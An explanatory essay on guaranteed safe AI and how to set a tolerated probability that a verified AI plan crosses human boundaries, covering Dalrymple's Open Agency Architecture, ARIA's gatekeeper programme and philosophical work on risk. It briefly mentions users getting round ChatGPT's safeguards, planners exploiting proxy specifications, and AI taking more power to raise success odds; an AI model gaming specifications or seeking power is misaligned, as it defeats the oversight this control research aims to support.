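# How much risk of crossing a boundary should a verified AI plan be allowed?

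## What does it mean to certify that a plan will probably respect boundaries?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping powerful AI systems under control by mathematical proof. Before an AI acts on a plan, a separate procedure checks the plan against a mathematical description of the world. The plan runs only if the procedure can prove that the chance of certain bad events stays below a limit. A plan, which technical papers call a policy, covers everything the AI proposes to do, including how it will react to what happens along the way. The ambition comes from older kinds of engineering, such as bridge building. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper argues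 that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to show figures of this kind, and that testing alone cannot supply them. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Some researchers want to define the bad events as violations of boundaries. A boundary here is a line that separates a person, a group or another living system from its surroundings and that others should not cross uninvited. If the allowed chance of a violation is above zero, somebody has to choose it.

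### Boundaries

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch defined a boundary as a membrane in a broad sense, meaning a physical or cognitive layer that separates a living system from its environment. His examples range from the human body and mind to the home and the territory of a state. He distinguishes boundaries from rules and customs because the layer exists in the world and its position is not just a matter of opinion. He was addressing a gap in bargaining theory. Theorists assume that each party has something to fall back on if the talks fail, but Critch observed that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it. For example, a person whose opponent can attack them at home for refusing a deal has no firm fallback.

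David Dalrymple, a researcher who also publishes as davidad, used boundaries differently. Writing down everything people value in a form an AI could follow looks out of reach for now, so he looked for a smaller goal that would still keep people safe while others worked on the rest. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he called the hope that such a goal exists the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that there is a list of human-understandable features of possible futures such that keeping every feature near zero makes it very likely that humanity survives. His main reason for optimism was Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work on boundaries. He made the condition explicit in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), where he wrote that people should keep a superintelligent system in a box and take out only plans for bounded tasks over a finite time that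 provably meet safety criteria, including that the plan does not violate the natural boundaries of humans.

Dalrymple's analogy is that you don't need a theory of music to know that your hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report this analogy in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) and add that Dalrymple hoped to define most of the safety conditions through Markov blankets. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, you learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside.

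A rule like this is deliberately narrow, and some of its results are odd. It covers violence and pandemics because they come from outside the body. Cancer grows inside, so an AI that only protects boundaries would have no reason to prevent it and might even count the treatment as an intrusion. A crude boundary-protector would also stop surgery, even when the patient has consented. Dalrymple has acknowledged this problem and hoped for a fuller theory from Critch that would account for consent, though Dalrymple did not see how to fill in the mathematics. A machine can therefore check only for violations that someone has defined in a formal model, and these will match the ordinary idea of an uninvited crossing only as well as the definition does.

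### World model, safety specification and verifier

Suppose an AI plans how a river's dams will operate for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues require three components to certify the plan.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the plan affects the world. For the river, it would have to cover rainfall, reservoir levels, the gates, the ground and the houses along the banks, but only in enough detail to state what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such models by how much safety each would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can interpret rank near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proved to be faithful simplifications of physical law rank higher still.

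A river planner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Eighty years of rain gauge records may justify a probability for a wet March, but no comparable records exist for what farmers will plant once they learn that water will be plentiful. For the second kind, the framework allows a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used when no single one can be justified. The modeller does not say how likely each distribution is to be the right one. The modeller can treat people in the same way, by listing a range of things each person might do, and the check has to succeed for all of them.

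One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough for this. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI can reliably carry out elaborate and dangerous plans only if its world is predictable enough to model, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model just makes explicit. The second reply seems the weakest, because a planner needs to predict only what its own plan depends on, while a safety check has to cover every way the plan could hurt someone.

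They also offer a formula that shows how much the guarantee depends on the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a plan takes one step a day for a year, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on any given day, which would be remarkably accurate. The allowance for model error over the year is then about 1 in 2,700, already larger than many of the limits one might want to set on the plan's own risk.

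The next part is the safety specification, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that a specification could use, in which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default level and an alternative event would have left them better off. They call this a starting point and don't claim it would be easy to apply in a large model. Specifications also often have to use a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and an AI that searches hard through possible plans is likely to find cases where the two differ. If the specification counts a home as flooded when a sensor on the doorstep gets wet, a plan could pass even though it lets water in through the cellar.

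The verifier is the procedure that checks the plan against the specification, relative to the world model. Verifiers are also ranked on eleven levels, from no quantitative assurance through various kinds of testing to proof. At the ninth level, the verifier produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, called the plan's certified bound. If the world model is right, the true probability is no greater than this bound. The bound may well be loose. A plan with a certified bound of 1 in 10,000 might have a true risk of 1 in a million that nobody managed to prove. Dalrymple accepts this in a reply under *A list of core AI safety problems*, because a plan whose bound is too loose to justify confidence stays in containment, and the effort fails without causing a disaster.

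An untrusted AI can do the hard part, which is searching for the proof, and produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks line by line. If the AI cheats or makes a mistake, the certificate fails the check.

### The formal definition and the set it leaves open

Dalrymple and colleagues put this into symbols in an appendix. Let A be the possible actions, O the possible observations and S the possible states of the world.

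- A plan π takes any history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set may contain a single distribution, or it may be a credal set.
- A safety specification ψ assigns to each pair of plan and world model a number between 0 and 1.
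- A verifier V computes or estimates that number. Its output is a set of values, for example an interval in which the true value must lie.

A guaranteed safe AI system is then the combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, on the condition that V(π, m) lies in "some permissible set".

If ψ stands for the probability of a violation, the obvious permissible set is everything from 0 up to some number p, but Dalrymple and colleagues give no value for p and no rule for finding one. Under a literal reading, a system satisfies the definition whether p is one in a billion or one half. The word "guaranteed" refers to the proof, while the system's safety depends on the permissible set, which must come from outside the definition. In the main text, Dalrymple and colleagues say only that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally ones that people have settled by deliberating together.

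With the set filled in, the test is short. Write K for the credal set and p for the tolerated probability:

For every model m in K: Pₘ(plan π causes a boundary violation) ≤ p.

This means that the probability that the plan causes a violation is at most p, whichever admissible model is right. In practice, the verifier proves that the probability is at most some number b under every model in K, and the plan may run if b ≤ p. The certified bound b depends on the plan, the models and the skill of whoever searched for the proof. The tolerated probability p, or the limit, cannot be computed and is the largest certified bound with which a plan may still run.

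Requiring a plan to meet the risk limit under every model in K is stricter than requiring it to do so on average. Suppose hydrologists cannot agree on next year's rain and put three models into K. Under the first, a certain plan floods a home with probability 1 in 50,000, under the second 1 in 20,000, and under the third 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 17,600, so with a limit of 1 in 15,000 the plan would pass on average. But it fails the test because its risk under the third model is above the limit. Adding blends of the models to K would not change the result, since the risk under a blend is never higher than under the worst model in it. A credal set therefore makes the test stricter as the experts' disagreement widens, even when the plan stays the same.

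*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written for a British research programme, states the test in nearly this form. It says that companies now put a finite list of questions to a model, estimate how often the answers are unsafe, and release the model if that share is at most p%. It then replaces the list with an infinite family of conditions the system might face, and requires the expected share of unsafe outcomes to be at most p% under every one of them. The new test covers more conditions but still leaves open how large p should be.

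The same document gives a sample specification that requires the probability of a certain kind of harm to be below 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. It counts harm that somebody suffers when the AI is in control and would not have suffered if the AI had done nothing and all the unknowns had turned out the same way. Dalrymple uses the figure to illustrate the notation and does not argue for it. The comparison with doing nothing matters more. Homes near rivers flood in wet years whatever anyone does, and without the comparison the AI would be held responsible for all of those floods, rather than only the ones its plan caused. But the comparison also requires the verifier to reason about what would happen in the same year both with the plan and without it, even though only one of these will happen.

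### Four plans for a river

Concrete plans make it easier to think about the choice of p, so we return to the river example, using invented figures. The AI plans how the dams will run for one year. A violation is a home that floods under the plan but would have stayed dry in the same weather if the AI had done nothing and the dams had run as before.

Farmers upstream, who want water for their fields, and a town downstream both stand to gain. These two groups are the stakeholders, the people whose interests count in choosing the plan. Each group's gain is its improvement over doing nothing, measured on its own scale, so doing nothing scores zero. The search has produced four plans, and the verifier has established a bound for each.

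| Plan | Certified bound on the probability of a violation during the year | Gain to the farmers | Gain to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 1 in 100 | 10 | 3 |

With a limit of 1 in 100,000, only plan A may run. Each tenfold rise in the limit allows one more plan, so all four are allowed at 1 in 100. The farmers gain more at every step. The town gains at each step up to C but loses at D, which leaves it no better off than B does, at a hundred times the risk. The verifier's job is only to get the table's second column right, and its output gives no reason to choose one plan over another.

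### The Open Agency Architecture

A system that produces such a table and then picks from it needs several parts besides a verifier. The Open Agency Architecture, which davidad sketched in December 2022, was an early attempt to name them all. It separates three activities that a single trained network would mix together: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting.

AI services begin by writing pieces of the world model. People review these much as programmers review each other's code, keeping a record of who has approved what and where experts have agreed to disagree. Other AI services, which Dalrymple calls elicitors, help stakeholders state what they want in the formal language of the model. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy every stated wish but that the stakeholders would hate. If the farmers have asked for full reservoirs in July, an elicitor might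 show them a year in which the reservoirs are full in July and empty in August. The farmers then correct the request before any plan depends on it.

Then a learning system trains inside the world model to find plans that do well under different weightings of the stakeholders' wishes. Dalrymple later proposed in *A list of core AI safety problems* that the planner's score should stop rising once the task succeeds with some reasonable probability, such as 98%. In an uncertain world, an AI can nearly always make success a little more likely by taking more power, and a cap removes the reward for doing so.

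While the planner searches, a simulator looks for ways the current plan could go wrong and feeds them back to the planner. The simulator's results come with formal guarantees. AI can make the simulator faster but, by design, cannot make it give a wrong answer. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the process should produce a certificate that each of the stakeholders' conditions holds with a probability inside a stated interval.

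Several plans will usually meet the risk limit, and the stakeholders will not agree on which is best. A bargaining solver therefore works out what each plan is worth to each stakeholder and applies a bargaining solution, a rule for picking one plan based on what everyone gains. The rule must at least never pick a plan if another available plan would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the river example, the solver would choose only among the plans in the table that meet the limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 rules out plans C and D, however much the two groups might have liked them.

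A plan that passes the verifier still needs the stakeholders' approval before it can run. They receive reports on the plan and on where the world is heading without it, and decide by some collective procedure, perhaps a weighted majority vote, whether the plan is ready. If it runs, the top-level plan assigns narrow tasks to subordinate systems that work for short periods, and the whole arrangement stops after a fixed time unless people renew it.

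In the 2022 sketch, Dalrymple wrote of features "near 0" and a "high probability" of safety, but he didn't define either precisely or set a tolerated probability. He also didn't say who the stakeholders would be, which was one of Kolly and Segerie's main criticisms. They found it unclear whether countries, religions, companies or future generations would be included, who would speak for them, and how much weight each would have. They also expected the method to be so expensive that the major laboratories would have to agree to pause for a year or more while somebody built the model.

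Others doubted that the plan would work at all. One commenter under the post found it implausible that anyone could use this method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, and thought that a method unable to manage a factory would not be much use. One of the two authors, returning to the plan later, was still enthusiastic but worried most that it lacked even a toy prototype. That seems a fair complaint, since the whole chain from wishes to certified plan existed only as a diagram. Verification itself had made real progress by then. Kolly and Segerie put the largest networks that researchers could verify at about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022.

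### The Safeguarded AI programme

By then Dalrymple had become a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. In early 2024 he published a thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, which he said largely superseded his 2022 draft. ARIA backed the programme with £59 million, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

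Its central component was a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to work out the consequences of what another AI proposes and to let that AI act only within agreed specifications. Dalrymple planned three strands of work: a common language and platform for models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to help write the models and find the proofs; and applications in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. He hoped that rival states and companies might find it rational to agree on this route together if systems inside a gatekeeper could deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and make the world safe for the rest in under 15 years. In a later edition of the thesis, he moved the social side of the work into the first strand and specified its tasks, which included setting acceptable risk thresholds and deciding whether a given system should go ahead.

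The plan changed in November 2025. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he told the agency that much of what the machine-learning strand was meant to develop would soon be available without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the main award. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

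Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), in May 2026. She gives two reasons for the change of course. One is the speed of AI progress, which led the programme to move £18 million from machine learning to its tools for modelling and verification. The other is that a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

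The new order of work postpones the question of the limit but doesn't remove it. A proof can sometimes establish that a given failure never happens in a piece of software, at least relative to the model of the machine it runs on, and then nobody has to say how much failure is tolerable. Such a proof is rarely possible for a system that has to cope with weather and people. Ammann's list of possible later applications still includes systems of this kind, such as energy dispatch and the running of water and wastewater works. Her example of a specification is also a rewording of the one from 2024, an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

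She gives no figure for the bound. Among the programme's social and political concerns, she puts first the problem of how to learn and combine people's preferences, because specifications reflect choices about matters like "acceptable risk levels". She asks how the people affected could make those choices in an informed way and regard the result as legitimate, including when nobody fully knows their attitudes to risk. She looks to public deliberation and bargaining solutions for help.

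## Why not require that the probability be zero?

A limit of zero would forbid almost everything the river's planner could do. Zero is still the obvious limit for anyone who takes boundaries seriously, because it fits the ordinary view that nobody may flood a neighbour's house to get a better harvest, and nobody has to explain why the number isn't slightly higher or lower.

### Storms and gates

Plan A, the most cautious of the four, might keep the reservoir a little fuller in June so that the farmers have water in July. Its certified bound of 1 in 100,000 might come from multiplying two probabilities: a 1 in 1,000 chance of a June storm too big for the remaining space, and a 1 in 100 chance that the spillway gate sticks during the storm. Engineers could add a backup gate that also fails one time in 100, independently of the main one. That would lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, and a third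 such gate would lower it to 1 in a billion, but no number of gates would bring it to zero.

A different plan would not bring the probability to zero. On the first day that a plan runs the dams differently from the old routine, it releases either more water or less. If it releases more, the river below the dam is higher, and a cloudburst over the town could flood a home that would otherwise have stayed dry. If it releases less, the reservoir is fuller, and a storm in the hills could make it overflow sooner. As long as the world model assigns some probability to storms of every size, every departure from the old routine has some chance of flooding a home.

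If the specification compares each plan with doing nothing, a limit of zero permits only doing nothing, which here means keeping the old routine. In his 2022 sketch, davidad proposed using this comparison to score only the AI's own effect for an initial period after deployment. If the specification instead counts every flooded home, a limit of zero permits no plan at all, because rivers flood in wet years even when the AI does nothing.

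A credal set makes a zero limit even harder to meet, because a plan fails if any model in the set gives flooding a positive probability. A zero limit also ignores the size of the risk, treating 1 in 10 the same as 1 in a billion billion. In a comment under davidad's post, one reader summarised the scheme and pointed out that it keeps enough information about probabilities that plans need not cope with the literal worst case of thermodynamics. In principle, the random motion of molecules could jam every gate on the river at once, and no plan can guard against that.

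### Where a proof of zero is possible

Zero is a realistic demand for some systems. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proof that the probability of failure is exactly zero, relative to the world model, among the strongest results. Their promising early targets include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

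In such cases the designer controls what can happen. A login program receives a string of characters and either grants access or refuses it. A proof can cover every possible string, so nobody has to estimate how likely any of them is. Similarly, for parts of the river system, engineers might prove that the control software never sends commands to open two gates together, whatever the sensor readings are. A physical limit can also rule out an outcome. If a steel stop prevents a gate from releasing more water than the channel below can hold, no command to that gate can flood the town on a dry day.

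Even these results depend on the model being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. A plan with a proven risk of zero can therefore still cross a boundary, so the allowance for model error remains necessary.

In an open setting, nobody can list everything that might happen. The outcome depends on the weather, the ground and the farmers, and an honestly built model gives some probability to a great many combinations of these factors. A modeller under pressure to reach zero could always do so by deleting the rare storms from the model, which would lower the certified risk without making the homes any safer.

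### Nozick's missing line

Philosophers who believe in rights have faced the same problem. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asked how likely an action must be to cause a harm that violates someone's rights before imposing that risk is itself a violation.

One answer Nozick considered uses expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act would violate a person's rights if its expected harm to them reached some fixed value, so graver harms would have lower cutoff probabilities. A natural choice for that value is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin is a violation. Suppose losing your life is a billion times as bad as losing a penny. Then anyone who exposes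 you to a one-in-a-billion chance of death has violated your rights, and hardly anyone could drive past your house without doing so. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to choose a different value.

Nozick suspected that the difficulty came partly from how the question was posed. Probability varies continuously, so almost any cutoff other than 0 or 1 will seem arbitrary if it is based on probability alone. A better theory would start from considerations "perpendicular" to probability and either derive a cutoff from them or do without one. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind, but he noticed that people already consider more than probability. Running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but a society allows the trains because they are valuable enough.

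Nozick listed three policies for risky acts: forbid the act, allow it if the person who acts compensates anyone whose boundary they actually cross, or allow it if they compensate everyone they put at risk. On the river, the last two would mean paying the owners of flooded homes or paying everyone along the bank. He thought paying everyone exposed was fairer but would cost an enormous amount to administer. Death is the hardest case because nobody can compensate the victim afterwards, though people could sell in advance the right to any compensation their estates would receive.

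Nozick also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the same freedom. Nozick objected that children who die from such risks never get the benefit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later proposed that exposing a person to risk is acceptable only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, a principle quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

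### Huemer's argument against absolute priority

Nozick left the line undrawn. Michael Huemer argued that anyone who treats a boundary as absolute will get into trouble wherever they draw it. The target of Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, is the view that some considerations always come before others, however much of the others is at stake. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before it looks at the second. Applied to the river, it means that no harvest, however large, could justify flooding a home. The argument runs as follows:

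1. If you know that an act would cross a boundary, no quantity of lesser benefits can justify it.
2. You almost never know this. Usually the act has some probability p of crossing a boundary, so the view needs a rule for p.
3. If the rule forbids every act with p above 0, it forbids nearly everything.
4. If the rule forbids only acts with p equal to 1, it forbids nearly nothing.
5. If the rule forbids acts with p above some threshold t, it will sometimes allow each of two acts, whether or not you do the other, but forbid doing both.
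6. If it is right to do one act whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both.

Each possible rule is therefore unacceptable, and Huemer concludes that we should give up the first premise.

He supports the third premise with the example of promises. Anything you do today has some chance of breaking a promise you have forgotten, so if promises are absolute and every risk of breaking one counts, you aren't allowed to do anything. Criminal courts face the same problem, because a court that must never risk punishing an innocent person can never convict anyone. The fourth premise holds because almost no outcome is certain in advance. If a rule against flooding homes forbade only plans that were certain to flood them, it would permit plan D and far worse plans.

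The fifth premise relies on the fact that risks accumulate. Two acts can each carry a risk slightly below t, while the chance that at least one of them crosses a boundary is above t. Smith and Jackson (2006) had already raised this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. The words "whether or not" in the sixth premise exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires alone may defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off.

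Huemer's alternative is to give a boundary violation a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of violation counts against an act with weight p × W. Rights could still override ordinary benefits in all but extreme cases. But a large enough benefit could outweigh even a violation that is certain to happen, which someone who believes in firm boundaries will want to avoid.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply by applying the threshold to each person separately. Two acts that endanger different people then don't jointly exceed the threshold, because neither person faces a risk above t. Huemer responds with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in several ways. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, along with its million innocent inhabitants. With a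 limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, since each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. It can't be right to prefer destroying a city, so a limit per person cannot be the whole rule.

A better reply caps the total value of the benefits. According to Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, absolutists face the difficulty that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk. Lazar and Lee-Stronach, and separately Black, avoid this conclusion by counting each further benefit for less, so that the total never passes a fixed value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies killing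 someone for certain, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%.

The threshold here is the ceiling on benefits divided by the badness of a violation. This is close to what Nozick wanted, because the cutoff comes from judgements about value and not from the scale of probability itself. It also deals with Huemer's pair of acts. Suppose the ceiling is 100, and each act brings a benefit worth 95 on its own and carries a 9% risk, which counts as a loss of 90. Either act is worth doing alone. Once you have done one, though, the other can add at most 5 in benefit, so it is no longer right to do it "whether or not" you do the first. The sixth premise and the absolute prohibition can therefore both be kept.

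The drawback is that, near the ceiling, saving another million people counts for almost nothing. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority in another way, keeping the strict ordering but ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Somebody still has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore, which is hard to distinguish from choosing a limit.

### Tenenbaum on duties and acts

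Huemer's finite weights and the ceiling on benefits both require multiplying probabilities by values. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Sergio Tenenbaum (2017) argues that people who believe in duties should refuse to do this. Multiplying makes sense if the aim of morality is to bring about as much of some value as possible. But in his view, a duty not to kill is a rule about what a person intentionally does, and it doesn't require anyone to minimise the amount of killing.

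On this view, a change in risk can change which act a person is performing. Killing someone, endangering them and exposing them to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. A person might be forbidden to kill, allowed to endanger others only for a very significant good, and allowed to impose trivial risks for small goods. Tenenbaum doubts that anyone can translate these categories into ranges of probability. He says he is such a bad shot that a passenger he drove home might be more likely to die than a man he fired at from ten metres away, yet only the man would count as endangered.

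He also replaces degrees of confidence with knowledge. If you must not serve meat to a vegetarian guest, you have to find out whether she is a vegetarian. Learning that she has lived all her life in Texas, and therefore probably eats meat, isn't enough. Once she has told you, you know, and you don't need to question her friends. But when the stakes are higher, the same evidence may no longer be enough for knowledge.

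Tenenbaum accepts that someone may be allowed to do each act in a series but not the whole series. A man who brings his dog to work imposes a trivial risk on an allergic colleague, since she would suffer only if the lift broke down with all three of them inside. If he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, he is doing something different, and she would have a fair complaint. Tenenbaum thinks this results from how acts combine and is no reason to give up duties.

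His view is harder to reconcile with a verifier than with ordinary moral life. He finds it plausible that a very small difference in risk cannot turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. If a bystander is running towards your line of fire, aiming a millimetre further away from her doesn't make it acceptable to shoot. But a numerical limit allows such small differences to decide whether a plan is permitted. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a plan with a bound of 1 in 9,999 fails and one with a bound of 1 in 10,001 passes. The best defence of the limit is probably that it is a public rule, like a speed limit, and has to be exact so that people can check it, even though the danger itself has no exact threshold. But then a certificate shows only that a plan has met the rule, not whether it wrongfully endangers anyone.

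### What a threshold keeps and gives up

A threshold does keep one important feature of a firm boundary, which is that no gain is large enough to justify exceeding it. Suppose, for comparison, that the farmers' and the town's gains can be added together, and that Huemer's weight for a flooded home is 10,000. Plan B is then best, with a gain of 7 and a risk penalty of 1, while plan D has a gain of 13 and a risk penalty of 100. Now suppose a valuable new crop raises the farmers' gain under D to 110. D's total gain becomes 113, which leaves 13 after the penalty, so D overtakes B, which has 6. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, D stays forbidden however valuable the crop is, so the people in the homes along the river don't lose protection when water becomes more profitable.

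Under a nonzero limit, people lose the assurance that nobody may knowingly risk flooding them for someone else's benefit. If a family's home floods under plan B, they have suffered what the boundary was supposed to rule out, yet the plan was allowed to run. The limit also lacks the kind of basis that Critch claimed for boundaries. The location of a house's wall doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but inspecting the wall won't show whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The test also doesn't distinguish between risks below the limit. At 1 in 10,000, plans A and B both pass, and B's tenfold greater risk makes no difference unless the stakeholders bring it up when they bargain.

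## What must be fixed before a tolerated probability means anything?

With a limit of 1 in 1,000, plan C may run and plan D may not. But that result depends on choices the number doesn't specify, such as the time period it covers, and whoever makes those choices could get plan D approved without changing the limit. Plan D has a certified bound of 1 in 100 for the year. If the risk is the same every month, that is about 1 in 1,200 per month, which would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000 per month.

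### Which floods count

A centimetre of water in a cellar and two metres in a bedroom at night are both floods, but they call for very different limits. A single limit for both would either block plans over damp carpets or allow far too many drownings. Technical work often groups minor and severe failures together. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want developers of robots and self-driving cars to prove that failures stay below a set rate. They score every scenario as either safe or unsafe, though their formula would also accept grades in between.

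One solution is to set a separate limit for each level of severity, say 1 in 100 for a wet cellar, 1 in 1,000 for water in the living space and 1 in 10 million for a death. Dalrymple and colleagues mention something similar, a curve that limits how often per year harmful events of each size may happen. The size of a harm also depends on how many homes or people it affects, and a rule about "at least one flooded home" treats one home and three hundred alike. Some industries therefore set separate limits on the danger to one person and the danger of large accidents.

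The specification also needs an end date. A plan that runs from January to December could leave the reservoir full on New Year's Eve. If the January rain then floods the town, a count that stops in December misses the flood. In the certificates that Dalrymple describes for ARIA's programme, a typical claim is that if one condition holds at a first time, the probability of another condition at a second time lies within a certain range. Somebody has to choose the second time, and it should be late enough for the plan's effects to show.

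### Per action, per plan, per person or per year

He and colleagues quote three thresholds for the wide use of machines: a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population" for self-driving cars, 1 in a billion per flight hour for aircraft, and 1 in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects. The aircraft figure is 100,000 times smaller than the robot figure, but that ratio means very little because flying for an hour and handling one item are such different amounts of activity.

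In the river example, suppose the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to each action and the AI resets the gates once a day. If each day's setting carries the full 1 in 1,000 risk of a flood, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one flood in a year is about 31%. If the limit applies to each plan instead, its strictness depends on how long a plan lasts. A ten-year plan would have to keep its average risk to about 1 in 10,000 a year, while a planner that submits a new plan every month could take a 1 in 1,000 risk twelve times a year.

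A limit can also protect each household separately, so that no home faces more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding in a year. If 200 homes each face that risk, the town should expect an average of one flooded home every five years. The chance that at least one home floods in a given year could be as low as 1 in 1,000 if one rare storm floods them all together, or about 18% if they flood independently.

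### All the harm or only the harm that the plan adds

Take one house by a ford. In a thousand years of typical weather, it would flood in 20 of them under the old routine. Under a new plan it would flood in 10, and in 9 of those it would have flooded anyway. The plan therefore prevents 11 floods and causes 1. Whether it passes depends on what the verifier counts:

| What the verifier counts | Result | Limit of 1 in 500 | Limit of 1 in 2,000 |
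|---|---|---|---|
| Every flood under the plan | 10 in 1,000 | Fails | Fails |
| The change in the number of floods | 10 fewer in 1,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Floods that would not have happened otherwise | 1 in 1,000 | Passes | Fails |

Dalrymple's sample specification for ARIA uses the last of these counts, which best fits the idea of a boundary. If a verifier checked only the overall change, a plan could divert floods from the east bank to the west bank and pass with a change of zero, even though it flooded homes that would otherwise have stayed dry.

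The drawback is that floods the AI could easily have prevented never count against it. In the Open Agency Architecture, davidad would count only the AI's own effects at first, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure. After that, the harmful features would have to stay near zero whatever their cause. On the river, a verifier might count only the floods the AI causes during the ten years it spends building flood walls, and then count every flood. Somebody would have to set the date of the switch, and a plan that passes just before that date could fail just after it.

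"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. It could mean that the old operators carry on with the old manual, or that nobody moves the gates. With the gates frozen, the reservoir might overflow in the first wet month, and almost any plan would look harmless by comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that also leaves the modeller to supply the default level. The default can also change over time. After ten years of AI control, the people who knew the old routine may have retired, which would make switching the AI off more dangerous than it was at the start.

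### Whose probability it is

The probability of a flood next year has to come from a model, because nobody can measure it by looking at the river. Where experts disagree, there are several models to choose from.

Suppose a levee protects the town. Most geologists think it stands on clay, but a few suspect a layer of sand that would let water seep through. The engineers give clay a probability of 95% and sand 5%, and compare two plans under a limit of 1 in 1,000. The steady plan has a risk of 1 in 2,000 on either kind of ground. The high-water plan keeps the river up against the levee, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 on clay and 1 in 200 on sand. Its average risk is about 1 in 3,900, which is lower than the steady plan's and passes an average test. But it fails a worst-case test, because its risk on sand is five times the limit.

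Which test is better depends on where the 5% came from. If surveyors have drilled under hundreds of similar levees and found sand beneath one in twenty, the average is a good guide to how often such plans cause floods, and the worst-case test rejects the safer plan. If the 5% is a guess, the average is also a guess, and the high-water plan would fail the average test too if the chance of sand were 20%.

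A worst-case test doesn't need these weights, but it gives great power to whoever chooses the models in the credal set. If the set included a single eccentric model in which every plan floods the town, the test would reject every plan. He and colleagues propose averaging over things that hardly depend on the machine, such as the weather, and assuming a reasonable worst case for things that respond to it, such as people trying to defeat its safety measures. That division seems sensible for the river too, though somebody still has to decide which worst cases are reasonable.

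### Letting the data choose the models

We could use evidence to decide which models should be able to block an action on their own. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to do this for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm may be too high.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the others' lower estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it follows its most pessimistic member, it cannot underestimate the danger. Real theories aren't equally credible, though, so the guardrail should ignore pessimistic theories that the evidence has discredited.

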